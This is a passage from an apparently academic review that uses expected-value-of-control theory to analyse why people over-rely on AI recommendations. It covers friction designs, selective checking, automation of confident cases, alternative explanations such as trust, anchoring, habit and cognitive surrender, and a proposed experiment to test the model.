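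A countdown delays acceptance. If it applies to every recommendation, users wait whether or not they check, so it gives them no direct reason to check. It may help indirectly, because users who can't do other work while they wait give up less by reading. In the earlier example of a doctor with a queue (w = 0.5), the best effort was 0.29 units. The best effort would be 1.39 units if a countdown left the doctor with nothing else to do. But a doctor who can answer another patient during the countdown will probably do that.

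Software can also make users give their own answer before it shows the AI system's. They then have something to compare the recommendation with, which a reader of a finished draft often lacks. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and an AI system 90%, their mistakes are unrelated, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will agree on 72 cases in 100, all correctly. In the other 28 the AI system is wrong 10 times, so a disagreement raises the error probability p from 10% to 36%. However, the doctor has to solve all 100 cases, which is the work the AI system was meant to save.

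Highlighting the relevant evidence makes checking more effective, which raises k. With L = 10, c = 0.25 and p = 0.05, tripling k from 1 to 3 increases the share of errors caught from 50% to 83%, while the best level of effort falls slightly, from 0.69 to 0.60. The user can ignore highlighting, so it isn't friction unless the software also makes the doctor open the line of the chart that names the test before sending the reply.

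### Forcing people to think

In medicine, a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor's quick judgment. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them with AI advice. They asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some worked without AI, and the rest had a simulated AI that listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with an explanation of how each compared in carbohydrates and flavour.

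Two of the designs showed the advice immediately, and one of these also showed a figure for the system's confidence when it was low. The other three were forcing functions, which required participants to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

People with the forcing functions overrelied less than those who saw the advice immediately, but they still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less. We would expect this if people prefer to avoid mental effort and the software removed the easy option without adding to the reward. The forcing functions gave more help to people with a high need for cognition, who were already more inclined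 to think.

The ratings matter because people can often switch off software they dislike, or learn to click through it. The meal task was also a short choice from two lists, whereas a person reviewing several hundred words of fluent prose may still not know where to look after waiting 30 seconds.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer material. Each of the 214 participants reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, GPT-4o had prepared a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

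Before giving a final verdict, one group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI system might have assumed. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just pressed a button to proceed.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Their evidence for this is weak. People who answered that question accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The what-if group overrelied the most, so the gap may be due as much to the what-if question increasing overreliance as to the assumptions question reducing it. The statistical test also treated each person's answers on different tasks as if they came from different people.

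A further analysis that corrected for this gave the opposite order. Its adjusted accuracy was 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if question. These figures conflict with the main results, although Ghosh and colleagues describe them as consistent. The analysis also makes the tasks with errors look easier than the others, although they were harder in the raw data. It may have predicted wrong verdicts instead of right ones, in which case the assumptions question would look helpful after all. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is not good evidence that either question is better than none.

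Separate interviews with 12 people suggest that such questions could help, because they led people to look at steps of the plan and source documents they had passed over. But the software showed the same questions for sound drafts as for faulty ones, so people spent much of the extra effort checking drafts that had nothing wrong with them.

### Which recommendations to check

A reviewer with limited effort can gain a lot by focusing it on the right cases. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other 20 each have a 15% chance, so there are 3.8 errors on average. With L = 10, k = 1 and c = 0.25, the 80 safer ones aren't worth checking. Each of the 20 riskier ones is worth 1.79 units of effort, or about 36 in all. The table compares three ways of allocating those 36 units.

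| Where the effort goes | Errors caught | Loss prevented, minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 risky recommendations | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| All 100 equally | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 20 recommendations picked by meaningless labels | 0.6 | −2.6 |

Checking the 20 recommendations labelled risky catches more than twice as many errors as spreading the effort evenly. But if the labels carry no information, those 20 contain only a fifth of the errors. Checking them then catches fewer errors than spreading the effort evenly, and the reviewer would be better off checking nothing. Extra effort on any one recommendation brings diminishing returns, so concentrating effort on a few is worthwhile only if they contain a large share of the errors.

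The labels don't have to be perfect. Concentrating the same effort on the 20 labelled cases works better than spreading it evenly once those cases contain about 36% of the errors, and in the example they contain 79%. The success of selective friction therefore depends on the risk estimate, unlike that of a blanket countdown. The dynamic bonus that Holstein and colleagues tested also depended on such an estimate, since it rewarded people for working alone only when the AI system's confidence was low. Asking for effort less often also gives reviewers fewer interruptions to tire of.

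Errors are hardest to catch when the system estimates their risk as low. When the reviewer checks only the risky 20 recommendations, about 1.3 errors get through, and 0.8 of them are among the 80 unchecked ones. Checking the risky ones more carefully can't catch those. If the system is overconfident and 5% of the "safe" recommendations are really wrong, four errors get through unseen instead of 0.8, although each of those 80 recommendations was worth 0.69 units of effort. Once users get used to marks of uncertainty, they may take the absence of one as a sign that they needn't check.

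Such errors are likely if the estimate comes from the same system as the advice, because one gap in its information can cause both the mistake and the confidence. If the system that drafted the norovirus reply had failed to connect the stool sample with the calprotectin test, it might have found nothing else in the draft to flag. An independent estimate would help, such as one based on how often past drafts about test results were wrong. So would carefully checking a random sample of unmarked recommendations.

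Where reviewers spend effort should also depend on the size of the loss (L) and their ability to find the error (k). At L = 10, a recommendation with a 15% error probability isn't worth checking if k is 0.15, but one with a 5% error probability is worth checking if k is 1.

### When to interrupt

Several researchers have studied the related problem of when an AI system should offer advice. In Steyvers and Mayer's simulation, the system can't observe how engaged the user is, so it infers this from how familiar the task is and whether the user's decisions turn out right. It then weighs the gain from advising now against the chance that the user will be less attentive later, and usually offers no advice on familiar tasks.

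The advantage of timed advice over constant advice depends on the simulation's settings. The reported gap of six percentage points comes from one illustrative run. In a broader set of simulations with the same default values, the gap was three points (86.6% against 83.6%). Under those defaults, users never make a mistake on familiar tasks. When users were right on only 80% of familiar tasks, the best policy was to give advice every time. Because the simulated advice is always right, the model can't be used to determine when a user should be asked to check it.

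Chess allows a test with real people because chess programs can identify fairly accurately which moves matter. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied a system that can intervene only a limited number of times per game. Suppose, using made-up numbers and ignoring draws, that a player left alone has a 50% chance of winning from a certain position. The strongest move would win 90% of games with perfect play, but it leads to complications, and this player would win only 45% after it. A simpler move would give them a 60% chance. The system recommends the simpler move and saves its interventions for the positions where the gain over leaving the player alone is largest.

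To estimate these chances, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games, with each player's rating as an input. In a test with 20 players and 600 games, the model's recommendations improved the results of weak and middling players. For strong players, they worked as well as those of Stockfish, one of the best chess programs.

The study is about giving people moves rather than asking them to check anything, but its method also applies to deciding when to ask for a check. The value of an interruption depends on what the particular person will do in response. A warning that would help a specialist avoid a mistake may only delay a trainee who can't tell what is wrong.

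Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, play full games. In some games, an AI system revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told the player that the moment was critical and left them to find the move. In the rest, it gave no help.

Both kinds of help were better than none. Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. A flag helped less at the time but improved the moves that followed. The flag alone gave strong players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while weaker players benefited less from it.

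EVC theory fits the results for flags well. A player who sees a flag knows that concentrating now will help more than usual, but still has to do the thinking. Strong players should gain most because their thinking is more likely to produce a good move.

Poulidis and colleagues think players who were given the move made mistakes later because their thinking was disrupted and they put in less effort. But the strongest move can also leave a player in a position they don't understand, the problem Narayanan and colleagues set out to avoid. Players slowed down afterwards, which fits this explanation at least as well as reduced effort.

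We shouldn't expect flags on AI-written drafts to work as well. The chess players were making their own decisions, and their flags came from a program that plays far better than any human. The flags an AI system puts on its own doubtful sentences are a much less reliable guide to where attention is needed.

### Leaving confident cases to the AI system

All of these designs keep a person in charge of every decision. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, argue for letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and asking people only about the rest. The latest version, from August 2026, reports a two-stage experiment.

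In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, and they could search the web. The researchers had calibrated the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

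People put in less effort when the AI system was confident, as the checking model predicts. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the system was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. Their overall accuracy, 73.5%, was almost the same as the system's 73.3%, but they were right on different statements. At a probability of 50%, where the system was no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When the system put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it.

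The second stage tested five ways of dividing the work, with about 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Who decides | AI estimate shown to people | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
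| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Automating the confident cases made the decisions more accurate and saved more than half of the human effort. Accuracy was also 1.6 percentage points higher than when the AI system decided every case. Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the AI estimate for the remaining cases made no detectable difference.

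This is a serious challenge to friction, because people lost accuracy on confident cases mainly by overruling the system, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, rather than by passively accepting its advice. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort did little harm to the quality of people's own information. Most of the damage came from overconfidence in that information. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI estimate properly would have added only 0.1. A forced delay on confident cases might not have helped, and could have done harm if it made people surer of their own opinions.

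The checking model allows for this result once it includes the chance of rejecting good advice. Better AI strengthens the case for automation. Agarwal and colleagues used their first-stage data to project results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. On its own, the model was correct on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The best policy would leave 13.9% of the cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and their help would add only 0.4 points of accuracy. If people decided every case with access to the model's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are projections, since nobody in the experiment worked with the newer model.

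The experiment counted every mistake equally, but the conclusion can change when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that 5 of 100 confident recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 2 of them but rejects 8 correct ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. But if a missed error counts as 10 units of harm and a wrongly rejected recommendation counts as 1, total harm falls from 50 to 38. A hospital might reasonably want that reviewer, unlike a website that sorts trivia.

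The participants were also members of the public judging isolated facts. A doctor who knows the patient may have information that the AI system lacks, and could find mistakes in drafts the system is confident about. A hospital would have to measure whether enough doctors do this to justify reading all of those drafts.

Automation needs a good risk estimate even more than selective friction does, because no reviewer would have even a small chance of catching an error in a draft that the system wrongly rated as safe. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate their estimates because they had a database of almost 42,000 statements with known answers. Few hospitals have anything like that for patient messages. Before automating any replies, a hospital would need experts to examine a large sample of drafts, including many that the system rated as safe.

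## Trust, anchoring, habit and cognitive surrender as other explanations

A doctor who sends a faulty AI draft may not have considered whether checking it was worth the effort. The doctor may trust the system or send drafts out of habit. The draft may also have misled a doctor who read it carefully. Some psychologists think people now hand over their thinking to AI altogether. All of these explanations fit the same mistake, so comparing them with EVC theory requires situations where the predictions differ.

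### Trust

Raees and Papangelis define trust in an AI system as an attitude that the system will help its users when the outcome is uncertain. In a simple account based on trust, people accept advice because they believe it. The checking model already includes a belief of this kind, the user's estimate of the error probability p. If trust is only a low estimate of p, it is an input to EVC theory rather than an alternative to it.

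The two accounts differ when the stakes change but trust doesn't. In the checking model, a larger loss is a reason to check harder even if the estimate of p stays the same. If belief alone determined acceptance, the size of the loss would make no difference.

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay reduced overreliance even though the AI system's accuracy stayed the same. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also varied the stakes. They asked people about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the language model almost always got these wrong, and they let people decline to answer. In the third numbered study, which had 843 participants, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

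| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for AI advice (out of 6) | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |

Money didn't help people without AI get more answers right, so it evidently didn't improve their memory of the films. But it made people with AI ask for less advice and get more answers right, which a fixed level of trust can't explain.

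But belief in the AI system seems to have mattered more than the money. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. People who had the AI system and money at stake answered 92% of the questions and got most of them wrong, losing an average of about 6 cents per question. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't measure trust or record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere.

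Higher stakes don't always help, either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve the overall accuracy of people rating material with AI assistance, and it did not reduce their overreliance. This result fits the trust explanation, but it would also fit EVC theory if the bonus was too small or extra effort made little difference.

### Anchoring and automation bias

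Anchoring occurs when seeing a number or answer pulls people's later judgments toward it, even when they try to judge for themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. On these accounts, the displayed answer can distort how a person interprets the evidence. A radiologist who has read that a scan looks normal might examine a suspicious shadow closely and still dismiss it.

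A researcher could separate anchoring from a lack of effort by having everyone examine the evidence for the same length of time and equally closely, but showing some people the AI system's answer beforehand and others afterwards. If people who saw a wrong answer beforehand found fewer errors than those who saw it afterwards, low effort couldn't be the reason.

Evidence from experts is scarce. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an estimate by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest from an experiment. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the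 suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Expertise didn't fully protect these radiologists from bad advice, but the ratings can't show why. Some may have looked carefully and seen what the suggestion led them to expect. Others may have looked less carefully because the first ten suggestions had been right. Accuracy fell less among experienced radiologists, which fits both explanations, since experts may resist an anchor better and find errors with less effort.

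More recent research on language models leaves the same ambiguity. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't improve specialists' performance. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. EVC theory predicts this, but people may also be easier to anchor when unsure.

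Marcoccia and colleagues cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias. This suggests that at least part of the bias depends on how motivated people are to put in effort.

### Habit

A habit is a learned action that depends more on the situation than on the current value of its result. Researchers test for a habit by training people or animals to earn a reward, making the reward worthless, and seeing whether they keep working for it. In a comparable test for AI advice, researchers would make a reliable system much less accurate after someone had used it for months.

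If a user keeps accepting the system's advice after its error rate rises, the cause could be habit, or the user might not have noticed the change. To tell which, the researcher would also have to ask how often the user thinks the system is wrong. With the usual illustrative values (L = 10, k = 1 and c = 0.25), someone whose estimate rises from 2% to 30% should go from not checking to applying 2.48 units of effort. If they report the new error rate but still accept everything, habit becomes a better explanation than trust.

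*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) argues that EVC theory can also explain habits. In their experiments, people learned to press keys for red or yellow lemonade and, separately, which symbols went with each drink. Seeing a drink's symbol then prompted them to press that drink's key more. The researchers then made one lemonade taste bad. When people had to drink what they earned right after each round, that lemonade's symbol stopped having this effect. When they could take the bottles away with them instead, the effect disappeared in the first round but returned in the second.

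Eder and Dignath suggest that overriding a habit takes effort, which is worthwhile only if the habit's result would be bad enough. They acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the results, but it makes a new prediction that people should fall back into a habit when overriding it takes more effort, even if its result is very unpleasant. For a doctor who habitually sends drafts unread, breaking the habit would add to the effort of checking.

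It is unclear whether accepting AI advice becomes a habit in this sense. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that habit may matter more than confidence alone, but its survey correlations can't show whether people would keep accepting advice after it got worse. Yu and colleagues found higher AI use among people who had started with AI, which could be the beginning of a habit.

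### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a task but keeps reasoning, as with a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a "System 3" that can replace both. In their view, surrender saves effort but also shifts control of the reasoning from the person to the AI, though they accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

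They tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, like the widgets problem described earlier. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

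In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and some had only 30 seconds for each. On the puzzle without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people with the time limit didn't rely noticeably more on the chatbot. They opened it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without the limit, and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6%.

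In an analysis of all three experiments, Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. They counted people as surrendering if they followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and solved the puzzle. Time pressure cut offloading by about 12 percentage points, but the share of people who rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one rose by about 8 points. The time limit may therefore have mainly made the puzzles harder to solve.

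The third experiment tested incentives and feedback together on 450 people recruited online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The table shows accuracy on all puzzles, including those where people didn't open the chatbot.

| | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
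| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reported that incentives and feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%, but that many people still accepted wrong answers. Both claims match the paper, which gives 20.0% and 42.3%, counting only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. Dolan's explanation that people double-checked the chatbot's answers is plausible, but the experiment did not record whether they did.

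EVC theory predicts this increase in rejection when a right answer is worth more. But lost trust could also explain it, because the feedback may have taught people that the chatbot was often wrong. Lost trust alone, however, should have made people follow the chatbot less often even when it was right, and they followed its right answers more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%). They must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which probably took some thought.

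People still followed some wrong answers, but this doesn't refute EVC theory, since 20 cents may not have been worth the effort and some people will have tried and failed. But failure to solve the puzzles can't explain all of these errors. With incentives and feedback, people got 64.2% right without AI but only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, so some of them accepted wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved. They may have thought too little because they expected the chatbot to be right, or its answer may have interfered with their reasoning.

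The experiments also can't show how often people surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people find tempting anyway, so someone who had already thought of the same answer before opening the chatbot still counted as following it. In the first experiment, a wrong chatbot reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect when they left it closed, there were about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 of these puzzles on which they opened it. That is serious harm, but much less than you might expect from the fact that people followed 80% of the wrong answers.

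In EVC terms, surrender is acceptance with little or no control, which is the best choice when the expected benefit of checking is too small. To show that surrender is something different, researchers would have to find that people adopt answers without looking at the evidence even when checking is easy, a mistake would have serious consequences and they know that the system is often wrong. If people checked more when the consequences were more serious, that would be evidence against a separate explanation. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a "supervision-sensitive" pattern in students' use of AI for maths as a sign of surrender. But EVC theory also predicts that supervision matters, if students expect to be penalised for careless work when someone is watching.

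### Whether EVC theory can absorb every rival

EVC theory can treat trust as a low estimate of p, anchoring as a lower k, habit as a higher c, and surrender as an optimal effort of zero. This raises the circularity objection again. The table shows three imaginary users who all accept every recommendation when the loss is 10.

| | p | k | c | Effort when L = 10 | Effort when L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
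| Trusts the AI system | 0.02 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds errors hard to spot | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.77 |
| Finds checking very tiring | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

These users look the same at first, but the explanations predict different behaviour when the loss doubles. Treating a rival explanation as an input therefore makes the theory unfalsifiable only if the researcher has no evidence for p, k and c other than the behaviour they are meant to explain.

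Fitting a rival explanation into the EVC model doesn't show that the rival is wrong, though. Suppose that seeing a wrong answer first halves the number of errors people find with the same effort. The EVC equation with the lower k can predict how hard they will check, but explaining why k fell requires anchoring. Trust could also be more than an estimate of p. If two people gave the same estimate and faced the same stakes, and the one who felt more trust reliably checked less, the model would be missing an effect of trust.

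### A direct test

A direct test would change each term of the checking model separately. Participants could compare AI-written summaries with a long source document, knowing that some summaries contain one planted error. The amounts below are suggestions.

| Term | What the researcher changes |
|---|---|
| Error probability (p) | A truthful label says that 5% or 20% of the batch is wrong |
| Loss (L) | Each missed error costs the participant 20 cents or 80 cents |
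| Effectiveness of checking (k) | The software does or doesn't mark the passages relevant to each claim |
| Cost of checking (c) | Opening a passage is free or costs 1 cent |

These make 16 combinations, and each participant could work through several. The fee raises the cost of checking by a known amount without making checks less effective, but it isn't mental effort. Making participants remember a number while they work would be more like mental effort, but it might also make them worse at finding errors, and the researcher would have to measure that effect separately.

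In an initial session, the researcher would estimate k by having every participant check some summaries for an assigned 10, 20 or 40 seconds and recording how many errors they found. Some participants would see the summary before the source and others after it, which would also test for anchoring. Effort discounting could measure how much money people would give up to avoid the mental effort of checking. Participants would fill in a trust questionnaire before starting. Shaw and Nave gave theirs after the puzzles, when people's experience of the chatbot could have changed their answers.

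In the main session, participants would decide for themselves how hard to check. Before each batch, they would estimate how many summaries were wrong and how many errors they expected to find. The software would record which passages they opened and for how long, and an eye tracker would show whether they read them. They could also complete the three-item scale that Wolczynski and colleagues used, which includes the statement "Understanding the AI was mentally demanding". These ratings can't replace the other measures because they don't separate how difficult the advice was from how hard someone tried.

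An especially informative test would compare a 20% chance of losing 20 cents with a 5% chance of losing 80 cents. The expected loss is 4 cents in both cases, so EVC theory predicts equal effort from a participant who accepts these figures and cares only about average earnings. A simple trust account predicts more checking when 20% of summaries are wrong, while a rule of being careful when a lot is at stake predicts more checking when a missed error costs 80 cents. People may give extra weight to rare, large losses, so the researcher should also compare cases where only the error probability p or only the loss L changes.

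In some batches, the source would lack the relevant passages, and participants would know this. Raising the stakes should then not change how much they check. To test for habit, the researcher would have one group review a long run of batches labelled 5% before the label changed to 20%, while a second group saw the 20% label from the start. If both groups gave the same estimate of p but the first group checked less, habit would be a likely reason, although that group might also be more tired. The researcher could reduce that problem by first giving the second group an equally long but unrelated task.

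The last step is to compare fitted models, including the full checking model, one in which only the estimate of p matters, one in which people repeat their previous choice, and one in which seeing the AI answer first lowers k. The researcher should first simulate participants who follow each model, to confirm that the analysis can identify which model they followed. The researcher would then fit each model to participants' data from some of the combinations and use it to predict effort in the rest, so that a model isn't favoured just for having more adjustable values. The best model should also predict how effort varies from one summary to the next, since a model can match the averages even if its explanation is wrong, as Ritz and colleagues found when they reanalysed the brain-scanning data.

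A follow-up could give people a live chatbot and let them choose when to consult it. Shaw told Dolan that showing people a supposed AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to use a real assistant. But the researcher would still have to control which answers were wrong, and people who chose to open the chatbot might differ from those who didn't. The prepared summaries are therefore better for testing the equation, while a live chatbot is better for finding out whether the results apply to ordinary use.
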